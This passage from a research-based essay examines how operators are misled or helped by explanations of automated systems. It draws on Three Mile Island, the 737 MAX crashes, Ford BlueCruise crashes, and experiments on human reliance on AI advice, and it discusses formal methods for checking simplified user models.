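An accurate display can also mislead operators if it shows something other than what they want to know. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, then failed to close, letting coolant escape. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the valve's indicator light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve was closed.

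The operators took about two hours and 22 minutes to stop the leak, by closing another valve further along the pipe, according to BTW Media. Meanwhile, emergency pumps had started automatically to add water to the reactor. The open valve was at the top of the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling system, so the water level in the tank could stay high while the reactor lost coolant. The operators, whose training had stressed the danger of overfilling the system, saw the high level, concluded that the system had too much water, and cut back the emergency pumps.

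The same false belief led to two errors. The operators did nothing about the valve because they thought it was closed, and they interfered with the pumps, which were doing what the reactor needed.

Other instruments showed signs of a leak. BTW Media lists unusually hot drain pipes, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump and falling coolant pressure. But no instrument directly showed the valve's position or the amount of coolant left. An operator who already believed the valve was closed had to explain each sign separately or reconsider what the light meant.

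The misleading light was only one cause of the accident. The Kemeny Commission found that the operators' training had left them unprepared. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, and the commission's staff noted that many instruments were out of calibration. A maintenance tag covered a light for a different valve, in the emergency system that supplied water to the steam generators. A light showing the relief valve's actual position would have removed a strong reason for ruling out the leak, but the operators would still have had to notice that light among all the other signals.

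Other investigations blamed operator error, arguing that the accident would have been minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on. The Kemeny Commission agreed that it would have been minor, but thought this did not address the fundamental causes. The same caution applies to blaming the light, because an accident can be avoidable at several points, and finding one does not show which was most important.

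### Would the missing information have changed the outcome?

An accident report normally covers one case and has no comparison group of operators who knew the missing fact. For MCAS, at least three flights had similar failures, including Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019.

| Flight | Had Boeing told airlines about the failure? | Use of the cutout switches | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
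| Lion Air, the previous flight | No | Used them and left the power off | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610 | No | Did not use them | Crashed |
| Ethiopian 302 | Yes | Used them, then restored the power | Crashed |

The safe landing shows that a crew could cope without knowing about MCAS, but the omission may still have done harm, because information can improve a crew's chances without being necessary. The three flights differed in crew, speed and training, so comparing them cannot show how much the information would have helped.

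After the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin to 737 MAX crews, and the FAA issued an emergency directive. Both warned that a faulty sensor could make the aircraft trim nose-down repeatedly, and directed pilots to the runaway-stabiliser procedure (both are appendices to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019). The bulletin did not name MCAS, although a separate message from Boeing to airlines did.

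The Ethiopian crew moved the cutout switches, according to the preliminary investigation, so they appear to have identified the failure well enough to choose the control the bulletin recommended. But with the power off, they had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, and aerodynamic forces at the aircraft's high speed made this very difficult. The crew then restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

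The FAA's directive did include a note that pilots could use electric trim to reduce the forces before switching it off. The Ethiopian crew would have had to remember this and apply the steps in the right order while dealing with warnings about a stall and unreliable airspeed. It is unclear whether they did not know about the note, forgot it or had no chance to use it. At most, the crash shows that issuing a bulletin was not enough. It cannot show that the earlier omission had no effect on Lion Air 610.

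The two crashes led the NTSB (2019) to ask the FAA to address how designers account for several simultaneous alerts when they assume how pilots will respond. The same caution applies to explanations, because a pilot who can follow a procedure in a quiet classroom may still fail to follow it when a stall warning is shaking the control column.

Investigators of the Lion Air crash identified nine contributing factors. In Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, the investigator Nurcahyo Utomo says that the crash would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. If he is right, the missing guidance on MCAS was necessary for the crash, but so were the miscalibrated sensor and the crew's poor coordination. The evidence can't establish his claim, though, because nobody can rerun the flight with a better manual and the same pilots.

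Hindsight makes omissions look more important. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff, one of the psychologists behind the fault-tree experiment, showed that people who know how an event turned out tend to think the outcome was more predictable than others do. After a crash, an investigator also knows which omission to look for. An airliner's manual leaves out many facts, but hardly anyone writes reports about omissions that never caused trouble.

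Evidence from people who did not have an accident is therefore especially useful. The Asiana case offers fairly strong evidence of this kind, because other 777 pilots shared the crew's misunderstanding. However, those pilots had presumably landed safely many times despite it, so it must have been dangerous only in particular circumstances, such as when the autothrottle went into HOLD and nobody was watching the airspeed.

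In the Lion Air case, the manual certainly left out MCAS, but the evidence that this affected the pilots' response is weaker, because nobody can ask them what they would have done if it had been included. The operators at Three Mile Island could testify about what they had believed, but memories of a confused morning are less reliable than predictions recorded before anyone knew the outcome.

### A gap in the manual of a driver-assistance system

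None of the automated systems in these accidents used machine learning, and their makers knew, or could have looked up, the facts the operators were missing. The accidents therefore cannot show how operators would respond when an AI system fails in a way its developers have not discovered.

A recent investigation concerns a system closer to AI, but the role of the omission is less clear. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. In San Antonio on 24 February 2024, a car travelling at about 120 km/h hit a stationary vehicle, whose driver died. In Philadelphia eight days later, another hit two stationary vehicles at about 117 km/h, and both their drivers died. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered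 away in either crash.

Ford designed BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph (about 105 km/h). Ford told the NTSB that it chose this limit because the sensors might mistake a sign or bridge for a vehicle, and unnecessary braking could endanger surrounding traffic. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a crash-avoidance system but does not mention the limit. It also does not specifically address the separate automatic emergency braking system's limited ability to respond to stationary vehicles.

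NTSB determined that the San Antonio driver failed to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation system, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation. In Philadelphia, it blamed the driver's alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. Contributing factors included the San Antonio car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle and the Philadelphia driver's speeding. NTSB did not find that the drivers trusted their cars to stop because the manual contained no warning to the contrary, and its probable causes do not mention either driver's knowledge of the manual.

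The car's camera showed that the San Antonio driver looked at the road ahead for no more than 0.4 seconds in total during the last five seconds before the crash, while the car travelled about 167 metres. The system had alerted him twice to look back at the road, 29 seconds and eight seconds before the crash. He later told police that he had seen "a black thing, and that's about all". His response probably failed at the first step, before he could diagnose anything or choose an action.

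The omission might still have contributed indirectly, as the Asiana crew's confidence in their autothrottle did. A driver who thinks the car will brake for a stationary vehicle has less reason to keep watching the road. But there is no evidence that the San Antonio driver had read the manual or held that belief. Through his lawyer, he declined the NTSB's interview requests, and he had earlier insisted to Ford that he was paying attention.

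NTSB focused on the car instead. The driver-monitoring system reset its five-second distraction timer after the driver glanced at the road for just 0.2 seconds, so a driver could look away repeatedly without triggering an alert. NTSB asked Ford to make the system detect distraction that builds up over many short glances, and to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. None of NTSB's six new recommendations was for Ford to add the speed limit to the manual.

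Driver-assistance cameras generally use machine learning to recognise vehicles, but the 65 mph limit is a rule that Ford's engineers chose and could have printed. Printing it would probably have made little difference to a driver who was looking at the navigation screen, unless reading it had persuaded him to watch the road.

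## Which added information helps, and when more does not

A fact is worth adding to an explanation if it improves what the operator does. In experiments outside driving and aviation, researchers have added many kinds of information, including how a device works, when an AI tends to be wrong and which inputs led to its answer. Some additions helped people catch errors, while others made them follow errors more closely.

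Most of these experiments asked people to accept or correct an AI's advice on one case at a time. Because this is a very simple intervention, the results are better evidence of how people notice errors than of how they would handle a more complex problem, such as an overheating reactor.

### Information that shows people what to do

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1984), David Kieras and Susan Bovair taught people to use a simple control panel with switches and lights. One group learned the operating procedures by rote. The other learned how the device worked inside before receiving the same training. The second group learned the procedures faster, remembered them more accurately, carried them out faster, and was much more likely to replace an inefficient procedure with a shorter one.

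In a second experiment, people who knew how the device worked found it much easier to work out the procedures themselves. A third experiment traced this benefit to information about how the specific components and controls were connected, rather than to general principles or descriptions of the components. Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works helps if people can easily infer from it the exact steps to take.

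In the chemical plant, an operator who knows that the controller resets the feed valve every control cycle can work out that the controller has to be off before anyone closes the valve by hand. An hour's lecture on how the engineers developed the risk score would cover far more of the system but would not help the operator work this out.

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) shows that a structural explanation can do little when the task does not call for it. In its experiment, 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing tools used one to write a job application letter. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the tool, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it generated its suggestions. The researchers deliberately put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

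People who watched the longer video learned more about the assistant, but their finished letters needed more corrections per word, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67). They also accepted more faulty suggestions per word. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, edited or steered the suggestions, and human raters judged the letters similar in quality apart from the mistakes.

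Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who felt they understood the assistant may have trusted it too much. Language may also have played a role, because the study counted English mistakes and about 67% of the group with the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the other group. Native language had no significant effect on how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but with 24 people in each group, that check could easily have missed a moderate effect. An eight-person pilot had also pointed in the opposite direction, with mistakes in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people with the structural explanation, compared with 22% for the others.

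The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that understanding a system does harm. But the longer video had no visible benefit either, as one would expect from Kieras and Bovair's findings. Knowing how a language model generates and filters suggestions does not help anyone spot a verb that disagrees with its subject. A one-sentence warning that many suggestions contained mistakes might have been more useful than the extra five minutes of video.

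### Information about when the system is wrong

An operator deciding whether to override a system needs to know whether it is likely to be wrong now. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) told some participants about a specific weakness of the AI helping them and did not tell others. Participants had to keep controlling a changing system, which made the task closer to supervision than most. The informed participants performed better, particularly when the AI was wrong.

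Developers can describe an AI's weakness only if they know about it. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tried to find weaknesses automatically. Their AI predicted whether a person in California earned more than $80,000 a year, and was right 80% of the time. They then trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict when the first would be wrong. Each branch of the tree ended in a group of similar people, so the researchers could calculate the AI's accuracy for each group.

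The study divided 272 online participants into five groups. Everyone practised on ten cases and then classified 40 more, learning after each decision whether it was correct.

| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, after being told that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
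| The prediction, the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone, by 4.5 and 3.5 percentage points (about 0.5 and 0.4 standard deviations). That is fewer than two extra correct answers out of 40.

The overall accuracy figure probably helped so little because it was the same for every case. Suppose a person who is right with probability h disagrees with an AI that is right with probability a. One of them must be right, because there are only two answers. If their errors are independent, then:

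odds that the AI is right = a(1 − h) / [h(1 − a)]

With h = 0.78 and a = 0.80, the AI has a 53% chance of being right, so the person might as well toss a coin. If the display shows that the AI is only 60% accurate for similar cases, the chance falls to 30% and the person should overrule it. At 95%, the chance rises to 84% and the person should give way. (Real errors are not independent, since some cases are hard for everyone, but the value of case-by-case information does not depend on this.)

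Such information can also mislead. Behzad and colleagues chose 40 cases, including eight that the AI got wrong. Four of these errors came with a suitably low figure and four with a high one. People who saw either kind of case-by-case figure were less likely than those who saw only the prediction to follow the AI on the low-figure errors, and more likely to follow it on the high-figure errors. They used the figure sensibly, so the quality of their decisions depended on its accuracy.

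The paper presents the figure for similar people as a sign that the AI is aware of its own strengths and weaknesses. It claims that this figure improved people's trust slightly more than ordinary confidence did, but the difference between those two groups was not significant. Participants never saw the reasons for the AI's errors. The researchers thought that showing the tree, which had 517 nodes, would overwhelm people, so they reduced it to a percentage. Participants made better decisions, but their ratings of how well they understood the AI did not differ significantly between the groups.

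### When the explanation repeats the error

The most worrying results come from nursing. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess ten historical patient cases. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the four displays they used:

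- the patient's data without AI
- the data with a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- the data with AI annotations that highlighted relevant vital signs
- the data with both the percentage and the annotations

Participants rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10, and did well if they gave high ratings to patients who turned out to be emergencies and low ratings to the others. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

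These percentages express the change in nurses' concern as a share of the gap between their average ratings for the two kinds of patient without AI. Suppose those averages were 8 for emergencies and 4 for other patients. A misleading prediction that moved nurses' judgement by 100% of that gap would lower an emergency patient's rating from 8 to 4, the average for patients who needed no urgent help.

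Adding annotations to the percentage did not significantly change the results. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, helping when the AI was right and doing harm when it was wrong. According to AI Frontiers, the algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own, and nurses got those cases wrong when they saw its predictions. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell when the AI was right, not that they had become lazy or handed it the decision.

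An annotation of this kind describes the inputs but not when the algorithm is unreliable. It also comes from the AI, so if the AI has missed a slow rise in heart rate, the display will probably highlight something else. The nurse then has two signs that the patient is fine, although both reflect the same mistake.

Nearly all the participants were students, and they rated their concern about historical cases instead of treating anyone. A nurse on a ward could also look at the patient or ask a colleague. But the effects were very large, and average performance could hide them. At the midpoint of each range, if nine in ten predictions were of the most correct kind and one in ten of the most misleading kind, nurses would do about 43% better on average, but patients with misleading predictions would be much worse off.

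In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues designed explanations that should have exposed the AI's errors. The 218 participants rated six job applicants using the applicants' CVs and an algorithm's suitability scores. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features had raised or lowered each score.

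The researchers also biased the bars in the charts for the wrong scores. One chart showed an applicant's final grade and English skills lowering their score, although the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. Anyone who compared the two could see that something was wrong, so the researchers expected explanations to make the wrong scores more surprising and lead people to reject them.

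People noticed the errors to some extent. They found the wrong scores less expected than the accurate ones, and their own ratings differed from the wrong scores by 27 points on average, compared with 15 for the accurate scores. But the explanations did not make the errors more surprising. People who received explanations gave ratings closer to the wrong scores than people who did not (p = 0.003), and they felt they understood the algorithm better.

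The harm was small. Having an explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how far people moved from the wrong scores, and this effect was found in an exploratory analysis done after the main hypothesis had failed. Every wrong score was too low, so the experiment cannot show what happens when an AI's scores are too high. The CV on the same page contained evidence against the score, but adding an explanation did not get people to use that evidence.

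### When people see more and catch less

An accurate explanation can distract people from the case they are judging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model. Some participants saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw the weight it gave to each feature. The model used either two features or eight, and its predictions were the same either way.

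People who saw the internals of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, which is the usual test of a mental model, but they did not follow its advice more closely when it was good. People who could see a model's internals were also less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, such as its prediction for an apartment with an odd combination of features. The researchers thought the extra numbers had probably overloaded them. The disadvantage largely disappeared when the researchers drew participants' attention to the unusual features. This warning added much less information than the full set of weights, but it directed people to the evidence they needed.

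Overload is one explanation for such results, and trust is another. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. About half saw a feature attribution with the AI's advice. The researchers altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time, and never told participants whether their answers were correct.

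They counted how often people abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice, and used a statistical model to relate this to how transparent people thought the AI was. Perceived transparency had effects in opposite directions:

| Route | Calculation | Effect on following wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directly | | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
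| Through holding the AI responsible for the outcome | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| In total | | +0.173 |

People who found the AI transparent were somewhat better at resisting wrong advice, other things being equal. But they also thought it more competent and held it more responsible, and both judgments were associated with following wrong advice more often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can persuade people to rely on an AI without helping them see when they should.

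The two routes are plausible, but this experiment does not show that the explanations themselves made decisions worse. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not perceived transparency, trust or responsibility, which they only measured. The explanations raised perceived transparency by just 0.192, so their effect by this route is about 0.192 × 0.173, or 0.03. The correlation between seeing an explanation and following wrong advice was 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people. Participants also answered the questions about trust after the twelve decisions, so some may have called the AI competent because they had already gone along with it.

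### Teaching limits or teaching responsibility

If people follow wrong advice partly because they hold the system responsible, training could instead stress that they are responsible. In *Drivers Don't Need to Learn All ADAS Limitations* (2022), Chelsea DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez compared training that taught drivers the limits of driver-assistance systems (ADAS) with training that emphasised the driver's responsibility for monitoring the road and controlling the car. They concluded that drivers don't need to learn every limit.

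This makes sense for cars, because the right response to most limits is the same. The driver has to be watching and then brake or steer, whether the sensors have missed a motorcycle or a stopped lorry. One general rule may also be easier to remember than a list of limits, especially since Beggiato's drivers tended to forget the ones they never encountered. The rule also covers limits that nobody has discovered yet, which is an advantage with a learned system.

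Responsibility training is less useful when the correct action depends on how the system works. The Lion Air pilots already knew that they were responsible for flying the aircraft, but they needed to know which switches would stop the nose from dropping. The training also requires people to stay alert while a reliable machine does the work, which Endsley's automation conundrum suggests they will find hard.

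Matschak and colleagues propose similar safeguards for AI advice, including a reminder that the final decision rests with the user and a requirement to justify any change of mind. They tested neither. Users might soon start to ignore a reminder that appears with every decision.

### Giving information in stages and making people use it

The same content can have different effects depending on how people receive it. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, a summary of a study for a 2026 conference, describes an experiment in which 32 people read an explanation of the data behind a property recommendation system. They read either a summary or a detailed explanation, either all at once or in steps, then rated their mental workload and wrote a critique of the system.

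The detailed explanation produced the best critiques when it was presented in steps, with a workload similar to that of the summaries. When it was presented all at once, it did not consistently lead to better critiques than a summary. Breaking the summary into steps made little difference, presumably because it was so short. People still preferred the summaries, so a designer who asked users which version they liked would have chosen a worse one for critiquing.

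The result is only suggestive, because each group had about eight people and the summary gives no effect sizes. Participants also had time to read and write, whereas an operator handling an anomaly may not be able to open a second screen. Any fact that is essential in the first minute therefore has to be visible from the start. Staged delivery is better suited to training and to displays for slow problems, when the operator has time to investigate.

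Making people work with information may matter more than how much they get. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), people worked with an AI that suggested trajectories, some of them risky. Ensuring they understood how good a suggestion was did not significantly improve their performance. In a second phase, some people had to interact with the numbers that rated each trajectory, while others only looked at the suggestion. Those who interacted made better final decisions and had a more accurate picture of the situation, although they enjoyed the experience less. The task was simple, and the researchers had designed the bad suggestions so that novices could detect them.

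Evidence from trained control-room operators is harder to find. In *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2021), Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson tested automation transparency with licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. By transparency they mean that operators can directly see the automation's responsibilities, goals, actions and effects. They found benefits, but not consistently across the kinds of automation they studied.

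Transparency in this sense mostly concerns the system's current state and activity. A display of that state, unlike a feature attribution for a past decision, could have shown the operators at Three Mile Island whether the valve had actually closed. The word "transparency" covers both kinds of information, which is one reason general claims for or against it are hard to assess.

### Why the results differ

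Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether people can check an explanation. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You can only verify when you know the answer*, gave 200 people decisions that ranged from easy to hard. Feature-based explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI for the easy decisions but not for the hard ones. An explanation can direct people to the relevant evidence, but they still have to know what that evidence means.

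An AI's verdict is easiest to check when the explanation points to something the operator can see and knows how to judge. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) studied factory workers inspecting electronic products and radiologists looking for lung lesions in X-rays. Both groups did better when the AI's verdict came with a heatmap showing which part of the image it was based on. If the AI reports a defect but the worker sees a good component at the highlighted spot, the worker has reason to overrule the AI.

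Morey's nurses also saw highlighted data, but the highlighting hardly helped them. Difficulty cannot be the whole reason, because nurses without AI easily handled some of the cases that these nurses got wrong. Unlike a visible defect, which is either there or not, a slightly raised heart rate can look harmless or ominous depending on what the reader already believes. If the display has just put the risk at 5%, the heart rate will probably look harmless.

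That suggests asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's, which Matschak and colleagues also recommend. This is unlikely to be enough on its own, because their participants formed an initial judgement and still gave up a correct one for wrong advice in about one of every twelve decisions.

Feedback may explain more of the difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments to see when people and an AI together did better than either alone. Explanations were associated with better joint results when people also received feedback, and with worse results when they did not. Behzad's participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, and the best group scored 82.5%, higher than either the AI or people working alone. The used-car participants received no feedback, so they could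 not learn which explanations to trust. Experiments with and without feedback also differ in their tasks and in the AI's accuracy, so the pattern does not prove that feedback caused the improvement.

If feedback is important, operators are at a disadvantage because they seldom encounter serious anomalies. A simulator can give them practice by letting them read an explanation, decide whether to intervene, and immediately learn whether the controller was wrong.

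## Testing whether a simplified explanation is safe

Any explanation short enough to use during an anomaly simplifies the system. A designer can check on paper whether a simplification is safe by comparing it with the system, assuming operators will believe exactly what they read. The designer can also test people who have read it, since they may forget parts or add their own beliefs.

### Comparing two models step by step

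In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion described a method for testing on paper whether a simplified explanation is safe. It starts with a machine model, which lists the system's states and the events that move it from one state to another, including events it triggers itself. The user model has the same form but contains only what the operator learns from the manual, training and display. The analyst also sorts the machine's states into classes based on the task. The operator has to tell the classes apart but can ignore differences within a class.

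A user model is adequate if an operator who follows it always knows which class the machine is in and which class the next event will take it to. To check this, the analyst starts the machine model and the user model in their initial states. For each event in the machine, the user model takes the matching transition, or stays in its current state if the operator cannot see the event. The analyst records every pair of states the models reach and tries all possible events from each new pair until no new pairs appear.

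This paired walk can find three kinds of fault, which resemble problems that pilots had in the cases above.

| Fault | What the analyst finds | A similar case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error state | The machine is in one class and the user model is in another | Asiana 214's autothrottle was in HOLD while the pilots expected it to control speed |
| Blocking state | The machine can change class through an event that the user model lacks | MCAS could push the nose down, and the Lion Air manual did not mention it |
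| Augmenting state | The user model contains a change that the machine will not make | Several 737 pilots thought pressing the approach button again would switch off the approach mode |

### Off, On and the vehicle ahead

Suppose a cruise control has three states. In Standby, the driver controls the speed. In Cruising, the car holds the set speed and is not tracking a vehicle. In Following, it keeps a gap behind a vehicle it is tracking. Pressing Set switches the system from Standby to Cruising, and pressing Cancel returns it to Standby from either other state. The system switches between Cruising and Following automatically as its sensors pick up or lose a vehicle.

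The explanation includes only two states, Off and On. The table shows both models at each point in one drive, along with the true answers to two questions.

| Event | State of the car | Driver's model | Who controls the speed? | Will the car brake for the vehicle ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Standby | Off | The driver | No |
| Driver presses Set | Cruising | On | The car | No |
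| Sensors pick up a vehicle | Following | On | The car | Yes |
| Sensors lose the vehicle | Cruising | On | The car | No |
| Driver presses Cancel | Standby | Off | The driver | No |

The explanation is adequate for determining who controls the speed. The driver always controls it when the system is Off and the car always does when it is On, so the driver can safely ignore the difference between Cruising and Following.

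The same explanation is inadequate for the question about braking, because On covers both Following, in which the car will brake, and Cruising, in which it won't. Cruising paired with On is an error state if the driver takes On to mean that the car will brake, and Following paired with On is an error state if the driver takes it to mean that the car won't. Both pairs are also blocking states, because the car can change class through an event that is not in the driver's model.

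An indicator that lights up when the car is tracking a vehicle fixes the explanation by splitting On into two states the driver can see. The driver also needs to know what the light means and that it can go out without warning. Otherwise, a driver following another car may not expect their own car to speed up when the one ahead changes lanes. The analysis doesn't include timing, so it can't show whether a driver who sees the light go out still has time to brake.

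A simplified explanation is adequate only for a particular task, and an anomaly can change the driver's task even when the car stays the same. On an ordinary drive, the difference between Cruising and Following hardly matters, so the manual can leave it out. When the car in front changes lane and reveals a stationary vehicle, that difference determines whether the driver has to brake. An analyst who doesn't consider stationary vehicles can correctly prove that Off and On are enough for the tasks they had in mind.

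### Finding the smallest adequate explanation

Heymann and Degani's *Formal Analysis and Automatic Generation of User Interfaces* (2007) gives an algorithm that starts from the machine and the task and derives a user model as small as the task allows. In outline, it works like this:

1. List every pair of machine states and cross out the pairs whose states belong to different classes.
2. For each remaining pair, look at the events that can happen in both states. If one of those events leads to a crossed-out pair, cross out this pair too.
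3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.
4. Form groups of states in which no pair is crossed out. Choose the fewest groups that cover all the states and let each event lead from one group to a single group.
5. Make each group one state of the user model, and drop the events that never lead out of a group.

For the question of who controls the speed, the first step crosses out two pairs of states, Standby with Cruising and Standby with Following. The pair of Cruising and Following remains because Cancel takes both to Standby. The algorithm merges them, so the smallest adequate explanation for that question has two states, Off (Standby) and On (Cruising or Following). If the driver also needs to know whether the car will brake, each state is in its own class, so none can be merged and the explanation needs all three.

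The second step separates states that look alike now but lead to different results. During a 737-300 take-off with the autothrottle connected, the engines are at take-off thrust at both 40 and 80 knots, but pulling back the thrust levers has a lasting effect only at 80. An analyst might put the two states in one class. The algorithm would keep them apart, so a manual based on its output would have to mention the 64-knot limit.

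There may be several smallest models, in which case the designer can choose the one that is easiest to explain.

### Adding only what the operator is missing

Degani and Heymann's method doesn't account for what operators believed before they read the explanation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from those beliefs. They work with planning software that looks for the most efficient sequence of actions for a robot to achieve a goal. Someone with a different model of the robot may think that its plan wastes effort or cannot work. An explanation consists of corrections to that person's model, and each correction must be true of the robot's own model.

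Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if the robot's plan π costs no more than the cheapest plan in the person's corrected model M:

C(π, M) = C*(M)

An explanation is "complete" here if it justifies one plan, so it can omit nearly everything else about the robot. A minimally complete explanation is the shortest one that justifies the plan.

In one example, a robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. The robot plans to pick up a block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. A person who thinks the robot can drive straight away will see the tucking as a wasted step. Telling that person only that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify the plan.

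Suppose the person then learns that driving also requires a lowered torso. They don't know that tucking lowers it, so they expect another step, and the robot's plan now seems wrong. The first explanation was true, but it was sufficient only until the person learned another true fact.

Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if this cannot happen. According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this approach, "no additional information about the robot model" would then make the plan invalid or worse than an alternative. The shortest monotonic explanation for the robot has two corrections, that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. It leaves out the requirement for a tucked arm, which was the only correction in the shorter explanation. A designer therefore can't count on making a short explanation monotonic just by adding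 to it.

Such explanations can be much shorter than a full list of differences. Chakraborti and colleagues deleted random facts from models in three standard planning problems. In the first two, the simulated person lacked ten facts. Two or three facts were enough for a complete explanation in one problem, and three to five for a monotonic one. In the other, one or two were enough for either kind. In the third problem, the person lacked five facts and needed four or all five. Software generated all the mistaken models, so these results show how much a designer could leave out, but not whether people would understand the rest.

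Monotonic explanations seem well suited to anomalies, when operators keep learning new facts from alarms, colleagues and manuals. But the method is designed to make the system's plan look like the best one, which is dangerous if the plan is wrong. Suppose the plant controller restores the feed because its coolant sensor has stuck at a high reading. An explanation that matched the operator's model to the controller's would pass on the false reading and give the operator less reason to intervene.

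The method also assumes that the designer knows the person's model, that this model is written in the same formal language as the robot's, and that the person can plan as well as the computer. The search slows sharply as the number of differences between the models grows. In one problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

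### Why learned systems resist both methods

Both methods need an explicit model of the machine, which a learned system does not come with. In the three-state example, the move from Cruising to Following was one simple event. If a neural network recognises the vehicles, that event may depend on the light, the shape of the vehicle and the images in the training data. An analyst can draw an arrow between the two states but cannot list all the conditions in which the car will switch from one to the other.

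The tracking indicator also becomes less useful. If the network mistakenly tracks a vehicle in the next lane, the indicator is on but the car may not brake for the vehicle ahead. Whether the car will brake no longer depends only on which of the three states it is in, so splitting On in two does not solve the problem.

Treating each combination of inputs as a separate state would not work either, because just 20 inputs with ten levels each have 10²⁰ combinations. The analyst could use a simpler stand-in model, but any proof would then apply to the stand-in, which may match the real system least closely during anomalies. An update to the network could also invalidate the analysis.

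Model reconciliation is also difficult to apply to neural networks. Its corrections are statements about what an action requires and does. A planning program stores such statements, but a neural network stores numerical weights, so someone would have to translate the weights into statements and show that the translation was accurate.

The methods can still be useful for the ordinary software around a learned component. Engineers usually write the rules for switching modes, going into standby and accepting a manual override, so an analyst can check explanations of those rules. One such rule sets the speed above which BlueCruise does not slow for stationary vehicles. For errors in the learned component itself, designers have to rely on testing the system and the people who supervise it.

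### Why satisfaction ratings are not enough

*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) describes ways to assess the quality of an explanation, users' satisfaction with it, their mental models, their curiosity, whether their trust and reliance are appropriate, and how well the person and the AI perform together. Satisfaction is easy to measure with a short questionnaire, but it is a poor test of safety.

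*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. One item on its scale is whether the explanation "seems complete". A driver who has never heard that the system has trouble with stationary vehicles has no reason to disagree. The illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work, may raise ratings further. In Gaspar and colleagues' study, most of the less-informed drivers felt that their knowledge had improved, although they understood the system's limits poorly.

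Hoffman and colleagues tested whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but only marginally significant with so few people. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements, so the result suggests that people can recognise a visibly poor explanation. It is no evidence that they would mark down a clear and accurate one that omits the fact they will need during an anomaly.

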